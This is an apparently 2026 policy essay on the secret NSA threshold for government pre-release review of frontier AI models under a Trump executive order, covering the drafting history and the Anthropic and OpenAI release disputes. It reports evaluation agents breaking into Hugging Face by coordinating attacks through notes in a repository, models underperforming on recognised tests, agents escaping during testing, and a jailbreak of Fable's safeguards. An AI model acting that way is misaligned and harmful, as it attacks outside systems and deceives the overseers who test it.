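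Outsiders can't easily judge the quality of CAISI's work. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have told the companies about flaws that the companies did not publish. CAISI can't show the public what it found, because in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

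Limited capacity weakens the case for a low threshold. If officials can run two 30-day reviews at a time, they can complete about 24 in a year. With 32 covered models, they have to make some developers wait, skip some models or shorten the reviews. A dangerous covered model could then reach the market without a proper examination. Kumar and Manning expected the growing number of models to strain governments in this way. They suggested reducing the requirements for less risky models while hiring more staff, or removing some models from the rules.

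Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA may not notice when it gets the threshold wrong, because its director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Liu proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that this would take extra time and resources but considers the burden manageable.

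### Screening first, then reviewing

A two-stage trigger could reduce both the delay and the work. Officials could use compute to pick out candidates, then run a short hacking test on each before deciding whether it needs a full review. In the invented example, spending 3 days testing each of the 20 models that the low threshold covers would take 60 model-days. If the test flagged all 4 dangerous models and 2 harmless ones, full reviews of those 6 would add 180 model-days, for a total of 240.

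| Rule | Full reviews | Needless full reviews | Missed models | Model-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 20 | 16 | 0 | 600 |
| High threshold | 5 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Two-stage, sound screen | 6 | 2 | 0 | 240 |
| Two-stage, screen clears 1 in 10 dangerous models | 5.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 228 |
| Two-stage, screen clears 1 in 4 dangerous models | 5 | 2 | 1 | 210 |

The last two rows are averages over many years. If the screen wrongly clears one in four dangerous models, officials miss as many as they would with the high threshold and cause 60 more model-days of delay. So the screen is worth having only if it catches clearly more than three-quarters of the dangerous models.

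Three days of testing may not reveal a model's full ability, especially if the model recognises the test and underperforms. Officials can allow for this by sending doubtful models to full review. Three more full reviews would add 90 model-days, bringing the total to 330, still little more than half of what the low threshold would require. Officials can do less about a dangerous model trained with too little compute to be screened.

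Screening also requires access to all 20 models, including the 14 that turn out not to need a full review.

### The case for a narrow threshold

Supporters of a narrow threshold worry about political power as well as delay. Loesel (2026) made this argument in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, a month before Trump signed the order. If officials must approve a model before its developer can earn money from it, they can demand concessions. They might first ask for protections against hacking and later object to the model's political answers. Loesel cited China, which began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Chinese regulators later withheld approval until a model's ideology satisfied them.

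Loesel was arguing against a reported plan for government sign-off. The order that followed explicitly rules out licensing, so his warning applies to what the programme could become. A narrow threshold would protect most companies from that pressure, but not the few leading developers, for whom a delayed release would be most expensive.

As an alternative, Loesel endorsed a suggestion from Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers share a model with CAISI a few weeks before release if it has "materially new capabilities." This would exempt routine updates and models that only match one already on sale. Someone would still have to test a model to find out whether its capabilities were new, so the proposal works best with a short screening test. The proposal would also miss a model that is no better at hacking than its rivals but has weaker safeguards.

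A low threshold closes the gaps in coverage that come from narrow criteria, but it can also create new ones. It may drive developers away, since the programme is voluntary, and it may leave less time for each review. The Congressional Research Service counts both as causes of gaps. Suppose the low threshold in the invented example is so burdensome that the developer of one dangerous model refuses to take part. Officials then catch 3 of the 4 dangerous models, the same number as with the high threshold, but they do 19 reviews instead of 5.

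### Models that developers use before or without release

Even a perfect threshold would not help with a model that causes harm before anyone plans to release it. In July 2026, during OpenAI's own testing, its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Nolan's summary of an account of their talk, OpenAI researchers Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton traced the incident to early May. Agents involved in evaluating an unreleased model were struggling with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes became a message board where the agents shared partial attacks and divided up the work.

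If OpenAI had planned to give that model to partners in October, the government's access would have begun in September at the earliest, well after the break-in. An earlier review might have warned officials how good the model was at hacking, but it might not have shown them whether OpenAI's test environment, which failed in July, was secure.

The most capable models may also stay inside a company for months. Kaplan's December article included results for three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. OpenAI's data from the previous month also included an unreleased model. A spy could steal such a model, the model's agents could escape during a test, or the developer could use it to build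 a stronger one. Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.

If a developer asks about an internal model, officials could learn early that it meets the threshold, but the order has no instructions for a model without a release date. The reported limits on staff access, if they apply to the developer's own staff, would restrict internal use only during the review, and the staff might have been using the model for months before it began.

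Officials could instead ask for access when a company first lets its staff or agents use a model. That would cover more of the danger but also many more models, since a developer may try several internal versions for each one it sells. If each of the 40 releases in the invented example had three internal versions and officials reviewed half of them, they would conduct 60 reviews, totaling 1,800 days of testing. Developers could keep working during those reviews only if officials did not restrict access to the models.

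Another approach is to monitor the company continuously. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They would check safety practices and report incidents, even when no release was planned. How much the government learned would depend on what the evaluators were allowed to share. For METR's October assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report.

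## Why the threshold was left open: the reasons and the objections to them

No official appears to have explained in public why Trump's order leaves the threshold to the NSA. The order gives no reason, and officials' statements about it mostly concern how few models they want to see and how long they want to keep them. Commentators have suggested reasons. The drafting history helps check these, because a leaked draft from May 2026 has the same wording on the threshold as the signed order.

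### From the May draft to the signed order

The White House first considered a much broader policy. In early May it was weighing a formal federal role in vetting all new AI models before they reached the market, according to a New York Times report summarised in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to block them. Others considered making early access compulsory or a condition of government contracts, according to anonymous sources cited in Mitchell's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026).

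By 20 May the plan was voluntary. The draft, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, let the government have a covered model for up to 90 days before trusted partners received it. Industry officials began receiving details on the evening of 19 May, two days before the planned signing, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. Some of them wanted the 90 days cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR.

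The length of the period largely determines how many models the government holds at once. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites Neil Chilson's observation that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had been covered, the government would have held about six models at any time under a 90-day period, two under a 30-day period and one under a 14-day period.

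On 21 May, the White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, without saying which, and that it could get in the way of America's lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he added, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

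Anonymous sources gave more detail. David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor reported that their campaign worked because it reached sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Earlier that week Sacks had reportedly indicated he would not oppose the voluntary framework. He then told Trump he feared it would act as a licensing system, slow releases and become mandatory under a later president, according to press accounts collected in Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the draft.

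Some of Nextgov's sources gave a different explanation, that several chief executives could not attend. Both may be true, but Trump himself spoke about the order's content.

Trump signed the revised order twelve days later. A comparison with the leaked draft shows how little he changed in Section 3.

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
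| Threshold | NSA's director decides, using classified benchmarking | Same wording |
| Ban on reading the section as a licensing power | Included | Same wording |
| Commerce Department's part in consultations | Director of NIST | Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |

A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with the shorter period and the voluntary framework. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the language against licensing. The May draft was already voluntary and already contained that language, so any influence they had on those two provisions came earlier in the negotiations. The lobbying in late May seems to have changed the length of the review but not the threshold. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI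 Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported industry pressure over the measure's scope, but the only specific objection it mentioned was to the 90 days.

### What officials said about the scope

The order's opening section, as published on the White House website, promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and to keep working with industry as capabilities evolve. On the day of the signing, the White House science office wrote on X that the government was not overseeing all new models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Sacks then wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed to cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". He gave Mythos as an example and excluded small updates such as the one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site, quotes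 both posts in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

Sacks's post is the clearest public statement of the intended scope by anyone involved, but the agreement he described is not in the order. Section 3(a) does not mention a step-change, and the NSA's director can choose a threshold that covers every small update. A step-change rule would also be easy to avoid. Officials would probably count a rise from 30 to 50 on a hacking test in one release as a step-change, but if a company spread the same gain over four releases of five points each, it's possible that none would qualify, even though the last model would be just as capable.

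Both posts explain why the administration wanted a small category, but not why the order doesn't specify how small. The official who told Axios in August that unclassified material need not be broadcast gave no reason for the secrecy either. Forlini wrote that it was unclear whether officials were protecting national security, avoiding comment from outside experts or acting from some other motive. The five explanations below are therefore inferences, and the record supports some better than others.

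### Rapid progress and rules for revision

Models keep outgrowing the measures people use to classify them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described the problem in July, less than a month before the benchmarking process was due. Compute figures have the same weakness. If a threshold has to change several times a year, an executive order is a poor place for it, and Trump was right to name someone who could keep it current.

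This is a good argument for delegating the decision. A president can amend an order in days, as the change from 90 to 30 days showed, but every amendment would give lobbyists another chance to influence him. It is a weaker argument for keeping the threshold secret, because the NSA's director could publish one and replace it whenever the tests changed.

Other governments already publish both a threshold and the rules for revising it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold, using criteria listed in the Act that include a model's size, benchmark results,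 autonomy and number of business users. Companies have a number to plan with, and officials can still act if an efficiently trained model below it turns out to be dangerous.

California's SB 53 has a slower procedure for changing its definitions. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Legislators then have to pass a bill to make the change. A 2025 US Senate bill would have been slower still. According to Biometric Update, it set a threshold of 10^26 operations and let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

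The more often officials update a figure, the less out of date it can get. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a figure updated once a year is up to six times too high just before each update. A figure updated every three months is never more than about 1.6 times too high (6^(1/4) ≈ 1.57). Fast progress is therefore a serious objection to a figure that only Congress can change, but a much weaker one to a public figure that the NSA could change on its own.

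### Protecting the tests

The case for secrecy is stronger for the tests themselves. Hickok (2026) strongly criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A test might use an unpatched software flaw that the NSA knows about, and publishing the test would give attackers a working method. Some results are sensitive too, because attackers who saw which kinds of defence a powerful model can and can't beat would learn where to concentrate.

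Developers could also train on published tests and raise their models' scores without improving the underlying skill. In this programme, a developer would more likely want a low score, to keep its model out of review, and could study the tests and teach the model to fail those tasks.

All of these dangers come from releasing the test items. Officials could still describe publicly the ability that worries them, such as breaking into a hardened company network without human help. OpenAI already publishes such descriptions for its own cyber levels, and no one seems to have argued that they help attackers.

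De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels at which its rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without seeing those methods. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI by keeping the tests secret and publishing a measure of compute or capability that officials update as the technology changes.

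If the government published a threshold, AI developers might aim for just under it. Nvidia did this after the United States published limits on exports of AI chips to China in 2022, designing a chip, the A800, whose connection speed was just below the limit. Whether such avoidance matters for AI depends on what the threshold measures. If a company makes its model worse at hacking to stay below a capability threshold, the public is safer. But a company could stay below a compute threshold by training more efficiently, and its model may be just as dangerous.

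Samuel Hammond proposed another way to give developers their results while keeping the tests secret. The NSA would hold a private set of tests and run a portal where anyone could submit a model for a score. A small company could submit a model early enough to change its plans, but developers would still have to trust the agency with an unreleased model.

Secrecy about the threshold also creates a problem inside the companies. Hickok points out that the people building a model may lack security clearances. A company could then learn that its model is covered but be unable to tell its engineers which ability put it over the threshold.

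### The NSA's expertise and its double role

Another explanation is that only the NSA could make the decision well. Judging whether a model could break into a protected network requires knowledge of such attacks, including methods the government keeps secret. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cyber skills found in parts of the national security agencies. If Trump's advisers couldn't make this judgement, they had reason to leave the threshold to an agency that could.

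The NSA's expertise justifies asking it to design and run the tests. But where to set the threshold also depends on how much delay is acceptable and how bad an attack might be, and expertise in hacking isn't enough to answer either question. The officials the director has to consult could raise these concerns, but the order doesn't specify how to weigh them.

Agency officials also have a reason to define the category broadly, just as developers have a reason to want it narrow. Early access could help the agency's offensive work as well as its defensive work, and its deputy director has said it wants access to "all" models.

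In the Federation of American Scientists article, Mingyan Liu objects to the NSA both setting the standard and applying it. The order tells the NSA director to set the standard but doesn't say which office applies it. Liu and Hickok both read the order as giving the director both jobs. That may be how the process works in practice, but officials could assign someone else to apply the standard without changing the order.

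Suppose the NSA both sets the threshold and tests models against it, and its tests underestimate models that attack slowly over several days. The agency would clear a dangerous model and find no contradiction in its records, because it used the same tests to set the threshold. An outside team using different methods might catch the error.

As a remedy, Liu proposes using outside assessors from federally funded research centres. The idea borrows from FedRAMP, a programme in which independent assessors examine cloud-computing services before federal agencies approve them. Besides MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Liu names centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, so that organisations can tell whether they qualify.

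These centres are independent of AI developers but not of the government. Several already work for the agencies that run the programme, and the Department of War, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The centres would be well placed to catch technical mistakes, but they might be less willing to tell an important client that it had defined the category too broadly.

The NSA may have won its role because of its expertise, its influence or both. According to a Washington Post story that Kahn summarised, the Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead role in testing models, while the intelligence agencies competed for it. The signed order put the NSA in charge of the threshold and left Commerce with a consulting role. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* identifies signs of similar politicking elsewhere in the text, including the White House chief of staff's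 role in designating covered models.

### Agreement among divided officials

A vague text can make agreement easier. People who want a wide category and people who want a narrow one can sign the same document if each group expects the threshold to be set where it wants, whereas a number would have forced one side to object.

Mitchell reported on 20 May that there were many differences within the administration and that the draft put off deciding what to do if a model proved dangerous. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, a group that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the risks seriously and wanted the order signed. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested approving models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, for which Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. Axios reported on 21 May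 that questions remained about which models would take part.

The two sides also seem to have understood the category differently. According to Axios' source, Sacks secured an agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models. The NSA later wanted to see "all" models, which is hard to reconcile with that agreement, but the order's text allows either reading. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, was harsher, betting that officials were classifying the process to hide their inability to agree on anything better than the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations.

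The May draft had the same vague wording in Section 3(a) as the final order, but the signing fell through. Trump signed the order after cutting the review to 30 days. CSIS infers that the shorter period was a compromise between officials worried about security and others sympathetic to the industry. That inference fits the documents better than the idea that the vague wording secured the final agreement.

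The two explanations may still be connected. A shorter review cuts the possible delay to a covered model by up to two-thirds, so a low threshold would be less of a problem for companies. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because he thought developers could now take part without delaying releases. That would be true if they could finish their remaining work during the review. OpenAI, for example, announced its model o3 about four months before releasing it, and a 30-day review would have fit within that time.

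Leaving the threshold vague may also have helped earlier, when the agencies were negotiating the draft that leaked. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because no one has published an earlier draft with a number in it, and no participant has said that officials removed one.

### Discretion and the case for flexibility

Many critics suspect that officials wanted to keep the power to decide each case as they liked. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that a classified threshold gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its reviews without public notice or consultation. Hickok and De Mooy worry that companies on good terms with the White House will benefit from this power. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft order, also warned that a classified benchmark and a role in choosing trusted partners would let officials "pick winners and losers".

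Suppose the NSA covers models that score at least 80 on its tests. A week before a company releases a model that scores 77, the agency lowers the cut-off to 75. Officials may have learned that models scoring 77 are more dangerous than they thought, or they may want leverage over that company. If the old and new cut-offs are both secret, outsiders can't tell which reason is the real one.

The administration had already treated similar models differently. In May it blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's wider programme for GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and AISI, according to Kahn. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. This gives competitors and customers a reason to want a threshold they can check, though it doesn't prove favouritism,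 since Mythos came first and was somewhat stronger.

Supporters of flexibility can answer that nobody yet knows enough to write a good rule. A Semafor columnist argued in August that the government wasn't hiding a finished method because "there isn't a ball to hide yet", and compared AI to aviation in the 1920s, when safe air travel was still decades of science and regulation away. If officials adopt a precise definition too early, it may exclude a dangerous model or include a harmless one. Human judgement copes better with unusual cases, such as a small model trained only for hacking.

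Flexibility also looks better compared with what came before. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that without an order, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms set case by case. They expected that a serious AI-enabled attack would then lead to hasty and excessive rules. An incomplete framework could prevent some of that. The programme is also voluntary, so a developer that disagrees with its classification is at least formally free to decline, which makes an imprecise rule less harmful than in a compulsory system.

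These points support a provisional rule better than an unpublished one. Officials could publish a rough description of covered models, warn that it will change, and reserve the right to ask about a model that doesn't fit it. Aviation rules were public while the science behind them was immature, and regulators revised them after crashes. The Semafor columnist conceded that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety in secret.

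De Mooy would add limits on how officials use their judgement. Officials would have to state publicly which kinds of capability count and how much evidence they need. A developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will be covered. If officials decide that the model is covered, they should explain why in writing, leaving out details they have to keep secret, and the developer should be able to appeal to another part of government.

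Critics have shown from the order's text that it gives officials wide discretion. No document or named official has confirmed why officials left the threshold open. They may have wanted that discretion, but they could also have written the same text because they ran out of time or trusted the NSA to work out the details.

### How other proposals would define the category

Bills and policy proposals published since June show that a public definition is possible, though each has gaps.

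| Proposal | What brings a company or model in | Whether a company can tell by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Classified cyber threshold | No, it has to ask |
| FRONTIER Act | Tiers based on revenue and spending | Yes, from its accounts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 10^25 operations of training compute | Yes, from its training plan |
| America First Policy Institute | A result that equals or beats the company's own best model | Only if officials share the tests |

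Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits and incident reports. According to a 2026 summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, a developer enters the large tier with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in qualifying spending. The very large tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

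The bill's revenue figure for the large tier is a tenth of California's, so the bill would cover companies much earlier in their growth. A company with almost no sales would still fall outside that tier, even if it spent $5 billion. The bill also defines catastrophic risk more broadly than the order does, since it includes biological and chemical weapons and models that escape their developers' control. It therefore suits general safety rules better than choosing which models the NSA should test for a month. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. It will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

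Anthropic's draft bill instead counts operations, using the lower figure that Sacks criticised. To stay useful as training becomes more efficient, the figure would need a rule for revising it more quickly than California's does.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, is mainly concerned about models that companies use internally for months before release. Its paper *Under the Radar* proposes that a company tell the government about any model that at least matches the company's previous best on the classified tests. A company whose best model scores 90 would report a new one at 91 but not one at 85. On its own, the rule would also require a report from a weak developer that improved from 20 to 21, but not from the leader for its model at 85. One version in the paper excludes the weak developer by limiting the rule to models that are covered or likely to be. The institute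 argues that without such a rule, companies could avoid the framework by slightly altering a model or claiming not to intend to release that version.

In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This fits the organisation's argument in May that officials should choose developers rather than individual models. Disclosure about a company's research methods doesn't depend on a model's release date or test score. Officials would learn sooner that a company was using AI to build stronger systems, but they would still need another rule to decide which of those systems to test.

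### The task force led by Jay Clayton

The administration may settle the question itself. In the autumn, Trump set up a task force on "super intelligence", chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

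At that meeting the task force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. Section 3(a) covers only cybersecurity. If the report leads officials to treat biological risks as seriously as hacking, they will need new tests, and probably an amended order, before the threshold can reflect biological risks. A White House account of the meeting, relayed by Bloomberg, mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

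Clayton and the other leaders also warned "all SI companies" that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, but did not say which companies they meant. One of the leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building the system through which AI developers will report breaches and other failures, so he will have to decide which developers it applies to. That decision could give the public its first official list or definition of the companies the administration has in mind, even if the NSA's threshold for models stays secret.

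## Whether sharing stays voluntary when the threshold is unknown

Trump's order calls its framework voluntary, while critics call it a licensing system. Part of the disagreement is over what "voluntary" means. Sharing a model is legally voluntary if no law requires it, but it is voluntary in practice only if a developer can refuse without a serious penalty. For example, a small supplier has no legal duty to give its largest customer a discount but may not feel free to refuse.

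Sharing under the order is legally voluntary, since Trump cited no statute that lets officials demand a model. However, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that a developer can apparently release its model despite the government's concerns, but knows that it could face legal and financial retaliation.

### The argument that the programme amounts to licensing

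Several critics argue that the United States now licenses frontier models in all but name. The Center for American Progress calls the system "de facto licensing". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime", according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that voluntary schemes tend to harden into expected practice. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

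1. A developer cannot tell whether its model is covered.
2. The government can restrict a model by using powers outside the order.
3. A developer that guesses wrong and releases a covered model without sharing it could lose its market.
4. Developers near the frontier will therefore submit their models and wait for approval.

The conclusion follows only if the possible loss outweighs the cost of waiting. Let p be the chance that a model is covered, and q the chance that officials would restrict a covered model they hadn't seen. Let L be the cost of a restriction and D the cost of a review, both in days of lost sales. If submitting removes the risk, it is the cheaper choice when

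p × q × L > D

Suppose a developer estimates p at 0.5 and q at 0.2, and expects a review to cost 30 days of sales. It should submit only if a restriction would cost more than 300 days of sales. If it can finish other work during the review and loses only 5 days of sales, the figure falls to 50 days.

If the threshold were published, the developer would know whether its model was covered. If the model was covered, p would rise to 1 and the 300 days would fall to 150, so the developer would have more reason to submit. If it wasn't, the developer could release it without worrying, provided officials restricted only covered models. Publishing the threshold would help developers whose models fall below it, but would not make sharing any more voluntary for those whose models are above it.

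These numbers are invented, and no developer has published its own. But the government's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 give some evidence about how large the risk is and whether submitting a model removes it.

### Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. The US government, AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

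On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. A Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these models needed the restriction. The restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

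Officials and their allies gave reasons elsewhere. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and export controls were a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both this account and Anthropic's. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic could address the first concern by repairing a safeguard, but it could do little about the second, which depended on the state of federal computer systems.

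Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the jailbreak to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

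The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

A published threshold would almost certainly not have changed this outcome. Nobody disputed that the models were at the frontier, and a test of hacking ability with safeguards off would have covered both. Coverage would have led to an invitation to share them, and Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing. The two sides disagreed about how well a model's safeguards must hold up before the public can use it, which the threshold in Section 3(a) doesn't address.

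A standard for judging jailbreaks might have helped more. Anthropic has since proposed scoring them on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little work they take to use, and how easy they are to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same things. Officials might have scored it differently, but the argument would then have been about test results both sides could check.

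The case shows that the government can take a model off the market without relying on the order, but not that a developer lost its market by misjudging whether its model was covered. Anthropic had let officials test the safeguards before it refused to withdraw the model, so early cooperation did not protect it. Other developers would reasonably conclude that refusing a request is dangerous, whether or not they know the threshold.

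Anthropic could also have lost much more than 18 days of sales. Nobody knew on 12 June how long the controls would last, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that the risk of another shutdown could have hampered those plans.

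Afterwards, Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It also offered the government's testers computing power for their research and staff to work alongside them. Anthropic had no public definition to follow, so it wrote its own and must judge which models advance the frontier enough to qualify.

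### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, citing security concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

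On 26 June, OpenAI gave a limited group access to the strongest version of GPT‑5.6, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners were due to get access and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees the government was approving it customer by customer. OpenAI's public description was milder. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company limited the preview at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. It also says that OpenAI didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default".

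OpenAI had rated Sol below its Critical level. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still gave its own reason for releasing Sol gradually, saying that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, and the company released all three versions widely the next day. OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Fortune (2026). A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a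 model.

Both accounts could be accurate. Officials may have given no formal permission, since no law required any, while OpenAI waited until they had no more objections. The delay would then have been legally voluntary, but whether it was voluntary in practice depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, which no official has said.

The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic, and the timing fits. The Information described a "new normal" after the showdown with Anthropic. But OpenAI also had reasons to cooperate that predate the controls. It had a testing agreement from 2024, and on the day Trump signed the order it published a policy paper that implied a network of government-approved partners, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. That article argues that leading developers gain from joining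 such a scheme because government approval gives them legitimacy and helps keep out competitors. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best path to a wide release, which he could have said whether OpenAI was cooperating willingly or out of fear.

A published threshold would probably have made little difference to Sol, since OpenAI's strongest model was bound to be covered. A limit on how long a model can stay with trusted partners before public release would have been more useful to OpenAI. The order sets no such limit, so OpenAI's preview, which lasted 13 days, could have lasted 60.

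A published threshold could have mattered for the cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. If the NSA had published a threshold above GPT-5.5's level, OpenAI might have had grounds to release Terra to everyone on 26 June. But OpenAI also reported that Terra and Luna became much better at hacking when they reasoned for longer, so a cyber test might have covered them too. It is unclear whether officials had asked OpenAI to hold back all three versions or only Sol.

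### The legal basis for restricting a release

The Commerce Department's power over Anthropic came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Act, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods and technologies need a licence to leave the country. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

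Lawyers doubt that letting someone use a model counts as an export. When a customer in Paris sends a question to Fable 5, the model's parameters stay on a computer that Anthropic controls, and the customer receives only an answer. For foreigners inside the United States, the rules treat access as an export only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

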